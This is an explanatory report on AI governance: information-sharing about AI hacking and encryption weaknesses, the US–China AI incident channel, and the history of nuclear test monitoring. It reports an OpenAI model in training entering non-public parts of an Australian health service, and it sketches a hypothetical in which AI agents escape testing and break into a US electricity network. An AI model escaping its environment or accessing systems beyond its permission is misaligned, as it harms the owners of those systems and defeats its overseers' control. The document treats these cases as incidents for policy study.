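UK AISI depends on companies for access to unreleased models. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and described the decision as part of its own commitment to responsible deployment. A company that gives access voluntarily can attach conditions or refuse next time. It might withhold its next model if the institute passed detailed results to a government that the company distrusted, and Britain would then know less about that model.

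Trade secrets are another barrier. Logs from an AI agent can reveal how its developer trains and tests models, and the July logs could also have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's security. Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction a month before OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner. Hugging Face controlled its own records and, as the victim, had less to be embarrassed about. US officials who wanted to reassure a foreign government in July would have needed OpenAI's records, which required either the company's permission or a legal power to demand them.

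Money can also affect what companies reveal. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to persuade investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models were safe enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). At the time, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. Such a warning may be accurate, but it may also impress investors, so a foreign government has some reason to want proof.

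Classification limits what governments can share even when they trust each other. A government that receives secret information from an ally normally needs that ally's permission to pass it on. If Germany asked Britain which algorithms were weak, British officials might know the answer from the United States and want to help, but still have to refer the Germans to Washington. Removing the secret details doesn't always solve the problem, because in this case the names of the algorithms are secret too.

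### How widely to share

The argument for restricting access to Mythos is that it gave defenders a head start on repairing 10,000 serious flaws. Countries outside Glasswing also benefit when a partner fixes a browser or operating system they use. But this does little for software that only one country uses, such as a national health system's records software, unless its makers are also partners. The head start was short, since the freely downloadable Kimi K3 also took over a simulated company network later in 2026. Epoch AI noted that critics of the restrictions point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and caused no catastrophe when it was released. This is only partly reassuring, since Epoch AI found Mythos well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

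The danger of wide disclosure is easier to see for the encryption weaknesses. If each government that learned the method had a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, with five governments and 1 − 0.99¹⁹³, or about 86%, with all 193 UN members. The 1% is invented, and it leaves out governments that would use the method to read other countries' messages. The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so a leak would expose old secrets even in countries that had since changed their encryption.

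Governments can reduce this risk by sharing the warning and withholding the method, as the NSA did. Other countries can replace their encryption without knowing how the attack works, but they need to believe the warning. The NSA is hard to trust because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2014 the US standards agency, NIST, withdrew its recommendation of a random-number generator after reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the NSA had another motive for urging everyone to change their encryption.

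If the attack is practical, the Americans could prove that it works without revealing how. Chinese experts could create a new encryption key and challenge them to break it. But officials describe no immediate threat, which suggests that the attack may still be too slow or expensive for such a demonstration. In that case, experts would have to examine the mathematics, which the companies are withholding.

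Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, made the case for openness the day before the companies' joint statement. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that cryptography is strong because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break it. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, and wants AI companies, security agencies and researchers to coordinate more closely. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

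The companies cited her article in their statement. They had earlier been asked to stop expanding their encryption research but had continued testing, according to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026). They argue that finding weaknesses before a model's release gives defenders time to act. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and other laboratories are not far behind, so others are likely to find the weaknesses even if these companies stop. This weakens the possible objection that the research creates a dangerous secret which somebody then has to guard.

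The same fact limits how long secrecy can be useful. If a rival laboratory finds the weaknesses in a year, Anthropic and OpenAI will have finished replacing their own encryption, but an organisation working to Britain's 2030 deadline may be far from finished. Until then, keeping the method secret protects everyone who has not yet switched, including people in rival countries. Even if governments never share the method, they have good reason to share their estimate of how soon others could find it, because hiding the urgency would help only those who wanted to exploit the weaknesses.

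## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open an incident channel, a designated line for warning each other of serious events. By early December, neither government had publicly explained how the channel would work, and their accounts of the agreement did not fully match.

### From Geneva to Washington

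American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the meeting prepared the ground for later talks but produced no substantive agreement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

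In November 2024 in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment had no means of verification, and neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by making it. But both governments published it, so each can hold the other to its own statement.

The next official round came in September 2026 and was the first under President Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The leaders had prepared for it when Trump visited Beijing in May. After that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts.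 The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned only an agreement to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

By then, trade negotiators had taken over from the diplomats and science officials who handled the Geneva round. Writers at Fudan University thought this was practical because the trade teams met often and had a stable relationship. They also expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

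Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent announced that the dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers trade and ends with one sentence about AI, which does not mention the alerts.

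Five days later, as Xi's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept the term "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only one of taste, but it could affect whether officials decide that the channel covers a fairly ordinary hacking tool built with AI, since "super intelligence" suggests a narrower scope.

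Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Two versions of Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the leaders' next meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed this subject.

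Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them. He also said that day he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) that Trump, back in Washington on 20 November, told reporters he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules together.

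Bessent was more specific. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision SI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. The first commitment is broader. A drone that picked its own targets during an operation ordered by a general would break the first but not the second. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

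The Chinese account contains neither version. According to the Xinhua report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump suggested cooperating on super intelligence as well as farm goods and energy. The report mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. This does not prove that Xi disagreed with Bessent's version, since governments omit things from such summaries for many reasons. But it leaves no public Chinese commitment on military AI beyond the one on nuclear weapons.

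| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep models away from non-state groups | A dialogue between the governments |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | A dialogue, and an American proposal for incident alerts | Talks on AI-related issues |
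| Washington, late September 2026 | An SI dialogue, with another exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Minimum guardrails, and humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

### No sign of a separate November round

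The promised November exchange does not appear to have taken place as a separate meeting. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a date by 17 November. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, the Chinese news organisation Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Officials may have met without announcing it. The White House might also count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue.

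The only public written records seem to be each government's own summaries. Without a joint text, neither side can point to an agreed definition of an incident or show that the other has failed to report one.

Trump has said he expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). They will have to divide their time between AI and trade. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The summit itself is unlikely to produce AI rules, because the American hosts oppose them. In July, sources were already describing it as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting, according to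 Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. Yang and Wang report that both sides agreed to draft an action plan for the wider relationship, which could instead include written terms for the channel.

### Chip limits and mutual blame

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. American officials believe these limits protect a lead that keeps their country safe. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up, according to Lim and Kok.

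Chip limits also give Chinese companies a reason not to report accidents. A full incident report would describe where a model ran and on what hardware. If a company had used smuggled chips, or rented them through a third country, the report would give American officials evidence for new restrictions. The governments could solve this by leaving hardware out of the required reports. The United States could instead promise not to use the reports for enforcement, but China would have little reason to believe it.

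In the weeks around Xi's state visit, Trump also made the dialogue look fragile by rejecting both global AI rules and calls to work with China on AI safety. His science adviser, Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A warning line is compatible with these positions because it doesn't limit anyone's models, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder how long the president will support it.

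Many Americans cite China as the reason they cannot slow AI development. Trump argues that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, and that whichever country leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). US agencies also accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. He also wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

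To Beijing, American concern about AI safety can look like a way to hold China back. China has accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over AI. Its Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei does not speak for the US government, but he combined a safety argument with proposals to slow China, so the suspicion has some basis. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had sought the September talks because it feared it was losing the race.

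Some people close to the Chinese government nevertheless want more contact. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

### What the 1986 nuclear convention specifies

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A closer model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected radioactivity. Governments adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and both the United States and China joined it.

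| Question | Nuclear convention | What the US and China have made public |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | "Serious" incidents, without a definition |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Named authorities, with contact points available at all times | No names |
| How fast? | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | Swiftly, with no number of hours |
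| What must a government disclose? | Time, place, cause if known, details of the release and its likely course | No list |
| How does the receiver check the warning? | No set procedure, but neighbours can measure radiation | No procedure |
| What happens next? | The government must answer requests for more information | No procedure |

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary outlet tied to Chinese state television, raised many of the same questions after speaking to people involved in the talks. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it argued that the November round should settle which incidents governments must report, how soon, what they must share, and what happens if they don't report. It also argued for reporting on scientific grounds, saying that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of past incidents.

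Three things helped diplomats finish the nuclear convention so quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had issued voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. Other countries could detect a large radioactive release anyway, so governments gave up little by promising to report it. The convention also left nuclear weapons accidents to voluntary reporting, so the nuclear powers did not have to settle the hardest question. An AI agreement could leave out military systems for the same reason, though their failures would probably be the most dangerous.

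The convention's wording is so vague that a government can sometimes argue it had no duty to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and the evidence pointed to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no government took responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm health, so even a government that knew the source could have made that argument.

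### One intrusion, hour by hour

AI accidents have already crossed borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in internal training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, EconoTimes reports. Australia is an American ally, so it was unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an attack. A similar accident between the United States and China would carry that danger. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

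Suppose a Chinese developer is testing AI agents, and some escape the test environment and use stolen passwords to enter an Ohio electricity company's network. After 20 hours, the electricity company notices the intrusion and traces it to China. After 30 hours, the Chinese developer realises what has happened. After 48 hours, American officials must advise the president on whether to retaliate against what looks like a state attack.

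Under the original American proposal, China would report incidents that could threaten national security, but Chinese officials might decide that agents that had only read files posed no such threat. A rule based on observable facts would leave less room for argument. For instance, governments could agree to report any case in which an AI agent enters another country's power, water, hospital or military systems without permission, whether or not it does damage.

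The deadline matters just as much. If the developer had 72 hours to report, as under New York's law, it could wait until hour 102, more than two days after the American decision. If it had six hours to tell Beijing, and Beijing had two more to tell Washington, the warning would arrive by hour 38. The deadline has to run from when the developer learns its agents are loose, because finding out why may take weeks. Early messages will therefore contain mistakes, and the governments would have to agree not to treat every correction as proof of a lie.

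Bessent and He can negotiate an incident line, but other officials would have to run it. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so each capital needs staff on duty day and night who understand a technical report. The Chinese duty officer would also need authority to send a warning without waiting for a decision from the top leadership.

The first message could be short. American defenders would need to know which accounts were stolen, which internet addresses the agents were using, when the intrusion began, and whether the agents were still running. They would not need the model's weights or details of its training. Sharing even this much might be awkward for China, since its intelligence services might want to keep using a weakness the agents had found.

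Codes exchanged in person could show the Americans that a warning came from the Chinese government. Showing that the warning is honest is harder, because a government caught spying would also want to call the intrusion an accident. The most convincing details are those a spy would want to hide. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was accidental, and China then tells them about two other break-ins that nobody had noticed. If China would do this 80% of the time after a real accident, but only 10% of the time to cover up an operation, the probability of an accident rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. If China only denied spying, which it would do in either case, the probability would stay at 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a warning should contain facts that the receiver can check.

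After receiving the warning, the United States would acknowledge it, preserve its logs and put its technical staff in touch with China's. It could also promise not to retaliate for 72 hours while both sides investigated. That would give China a strong reason to report, but an attacker could use a false report to delay retaliation by three days. The promise should therefore lapse if the intrusion continues after China says it has stopped.

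### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline, a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. Operators tested it every hour. During the Middle East war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship. The message was useful because Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying.

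The United States has had more trouble reaching China during crises. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone with authority to talk, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

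In these cases, Chinese leaders may have needed time to agree on a position, and refusing to talk was also a way to show anger. The equipment was not the main problem in any of them. China has also suspended whole channels for political reasons, including several military contacts after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. A collapse of the trade truce could similarly interrupt an AI channel that depends on the trade teams.

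A written alert avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require a reply. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted a conversation, which China could refuse. The recipients of an alert can use its technical details even if their leaders are too angry to respond. But an alert doesn't help if the government responsible for the accident never sends one.

### Whether the channel needs trust

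Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, says that the two sides need only acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities, without first establishing strategic trust. This is largely true of the Ohio case, because China would be protecting itself from retaliation for something it had not ordered. Suppose that admitting the accident would do China 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and demands for compensation, and that being identified after staying silent would do 40. Sending a warning is then the better choice if the chance of being identified is above 25%. China does not have to trust the United States to be generous, but it does have to expect the Americans to believe the warning. If they treat it as a confession to a deliberate attack, admitting the accident could be as harmful as being caught.

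Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the mechanism is easily achievable but questions whether governments will use it effectively. His doubt is well founded for accidents that leave no trace abroad. If a model copied itself to other machines inside its developer's own network, foreign governments would probably not find out. The developer's government would then lose almost nothing by staying silent, although other governments would want to know about such near misses before a worse failure. Harjani also points out that the arrangement does not include companies, which are usually the first to know.

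Regular use of the channel would make a warning less alarming and might make it more believable. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder progress. The governments could also test the channel every week and use it for minor cases, such as a criminal group's misuse of a freely available model. Duty officers would then know each other's procedures, and a message would not by itself suggest a crisis.

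Even a well-used incident channel operates only after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent had expected them to exchange testing practices, which would be a modest start. Agreeing on common requirements for developers would be much harder while Trump opposes strong regulation.

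## Nuclear test monitoring between rivals

A government that receives another's account of an event through an incident channel must decide whether to believe it. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear tests. In the late 1950s they rejected each other's measurements. By the late 1990s both countries, along with most other governments, were receiving data from the same network of instruments.

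### The Geneva network of 1958

In the 1950s, atmospheric nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and pressure for a ban grew. The Soviet government wanted to stop testing first and set up controls later, because it thought inspectors would spy. The American government wanted controls first, because it feared secret Soviet tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the two sides tried to settle this disagreement through a technical conference.

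The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, the scientists came from the United States, Britain, France, Canada, the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. President Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the US government wanted to find out whether one was feasible.

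The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. They would combine sound waves with samples of radioactive debris, since a volcanic eruption or a meteor can sound like a bomb, as the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* explains. Underground tests were harder. If the debris stays below ground, outsiders have only the seismic waves, and earthquakes make those too. The experts had data from a single contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

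The only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was "first motion", the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. Western scientists pointed out that anyone could reverse a recording by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations that the Soviet Union ran alone.

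The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, but two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his plan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, the final report estimated that 20 (the Soviet figure) to 100 (the American figure) earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton tests.

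The experts did not agree on who would decide whether to inspect unexplained events. The Western delegates wanted every such event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet delegates wanted a commission to consider each case, with a veto for every member.

### New data and the "big hole"

Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October 1958. On 5 January 1959, the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected for their size. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, this meant that perhaps 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes could be mistaken for a bomb of a given yield. The Geneva network would identify 90% of events only above 20 kilotons, rather than above five kilotons.

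Soviet negotiators refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. *Time* reported that the Americans had regretted their offer of 180 stations ever since making it, while the Russians embraced it as if it were their own. The two sides also disagreed about who would staff the stations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva* reported that in February the Soviet delegate rejected international staff even in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden.

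Soviet scientists examined the seismic data late in 1959, and some of their criticism was sound. Fewer than 30 stations were calibrated well enough to measure the two most useful explosions. Some of those stations lay in the "shadow zone", 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves. Including them made the explosions look smaller and the problem of telling explosions from earthquakes look worse.

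The American estimates turned out to be badly wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. The error was probably honest, since American officials publicly lowered some of the underlying estimates in 1962. But the Soviet government could not have known it was honest in 1959, when the new figures favoured opponents of a ban.

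A second American finding did more damage to the talks. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would flex the surrounding rock without crushing it. This effect, called decoupling, could in theory make the seismic signal 300 times smaller, though a US government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Hans Bethe, the physicist who helped present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

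The Americans reasonably answered that a monitoring system has to work against a government that is trying to beat it. But the theory also made cheating look easier than it was. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started digging it.

The scientists' last working group ended in 1959 without a joint statement. It attached separate Soviet, British and American views to a description of its meetings.

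### How many inspections?

With the findings in dispute, the negotiators bargained over the number of inspections on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed earlier | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

By 1962 the Americans expected 10 to 15 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there were 15, that three of them were secret tests, and that an inspector would always recognise a test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 52% chance of finding at least one test, and nine would have a 96% chance, so the gap between the offers of three and nine was large. But if better seismology had cut the unexplained events to five, including the same three tests, even three inspections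 would have been certain to find one. Shared data can replace some inspections, which is relevant to proposals for checking AI commitments.

An American test in December 1961 reduced confidence in seismic monitoring. Seismic waves from a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt formation suggested a depth of about 130 kilometres, but the true depth was about 350 metres. Analysts would have called it an earthquake, and under the rules Moscow had proposed, it would have fallen outside the area that inspectors could visit.

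After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both governments became more flexible. American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that could record on Soviet soil without foreign staff. The Americans thought seven might be enough, but the Soviet government would accept only three. Opposition was also growing in the US Senate, where President Kennedy needed a two-thirds vote.

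In July 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to a ban that left out underground tests. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions, because each country could monitor those places with its own equipment. It greatly reduced fallout but barely slowed weapons development, since the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

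Those tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in Geneva. They found that an earthquake makes much larger surface waves than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. The first results came in 1963, too late for the negotiators. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have done about ten times better. Better seismology might still not have produced a full ban, because influential Americans wanted to keep testing for military reasons.

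### One magnitude, two yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified it at first, but both said they would respect the limit. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The charge depended on estimating the tests' yields from their seismic magnitudes.

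Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic wave, corrected for distance. Seismologists relate it to the yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula *m* = *A* + *B* log₁₀ *Y*, and find the constants *A* and *B* from explosions of known size. Richards and Zavales give published versions for Nevada and for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
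- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada constants to this magnitude gets log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81, or about 2.67. That gives a yield of about 465 kilotons, about three times the true figure.

| Magnitude | Yield with Nevada constants | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants | Ratio |
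|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 11 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons | 4.2 |
| 5.68 | 150 kilotons | 44 kilotons | 3.4 |
| 6.08 | 465 kilotons | 150 kilotons | 3.1 |

With the Nevada constants, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a breach.

*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, explains that the difference comes from the rock deep beneath the sites. The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits waves strongly. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot zone, so seismologists checked this explanation by comparing them with the waves that pass through it. The comparison showed a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units between the sites, about what the two formulas imply at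 150 kilotons.

US officials knew about the problem and subtracted a correction, so their error was smaller than the one in the table, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be. Scientific panels repeatedly advised the government to increase it, and the government did so several times. Evernden and Marsh (1987) argued in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that failing to account properly for the geology had led to false claims of cheating.

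The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposite view. It called any correction an educated guess, and argued that tests at the same site could still be compared with each other and that this revealed a suspicious pattern. The correction was uncertain, because nobody in the West had independently measured a Soviet test on site. But comparing Soviet tests with each other shows only which were larger, not whether the largest was 150 kilotons or 300, unless the size of at least one explosion is known.

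More data of the same kind would not have helped, because averaging reduces random error but does not change the error from the rock. If random error may put a single estimate off by a factor of two, averaging ten equal tests reduces that error to a factor of about 1.25.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. Roughly as many American tests did when analysts used the same methods. These results would be expected if both countries were testing close to the 150-kiloton limit, since about half of all tests at exactly that yield would measure slightly higher. Statistical studies concluded that the Soviet Union was observing the limit. One of the first was by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to favour Moscow.

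### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk site. Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size nearby. One station clearly recorded a ten-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand were arriving at the same time. The results showed how well seismic waves travel through the local rock, which was the central question in the yield dispute.

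When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1987, it had the stations' instruments switched off during tests, which seriously limited their value. Still, Americans had worked beside a Soviet test site, after the Soviet government had treated foreign monitors as spies for three decades. A private group could arrange this more easily than the US government, which might have had to offer the Soviet Union similar access in return.

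The Reagan administration wanted its own equipment at the Soviet test site. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of two for its seismic estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic estimates could be about as accurate once the site had been calibrated, without requiring foreign staff at every test.

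Meanwhile the 1974 treaty was "in Senate limbo, mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon writes in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 tested on-site and seismic methods of measuring yield on the same explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site measurements. Their uncertainty at the 68% confidence level was a factor of 1.28, or roughly 88 to 145 kilotons.

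The explosion supported the conversion that seismologists had used for earlier Soviet tests, though a single explosion could not prove that all of those tests had been legal. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

### Rehearsing the exchange of data

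The joint experiment involved one test site in each of two countries. A worldwide network grew out of the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 after a Swedish proposal. Its members came from Western, communist and neutral countries. They worked on how to exchange seismic data and left diplomats to decide whether to ban tests. This let them continue through years without test-ban negotiations.

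The group ran three large trials. In 1984 the participating countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, so each country could check another's reading of a signal. The third trial began in 1995 and sent continuous data to an experimental centre near Washington. The trials let technicians find problems like the argument over seismometer types that had blocked discussion in 1959, before any country used the data to accuse another. The pilot test by AI institutes similarly uncovered Singapore's scoring error.

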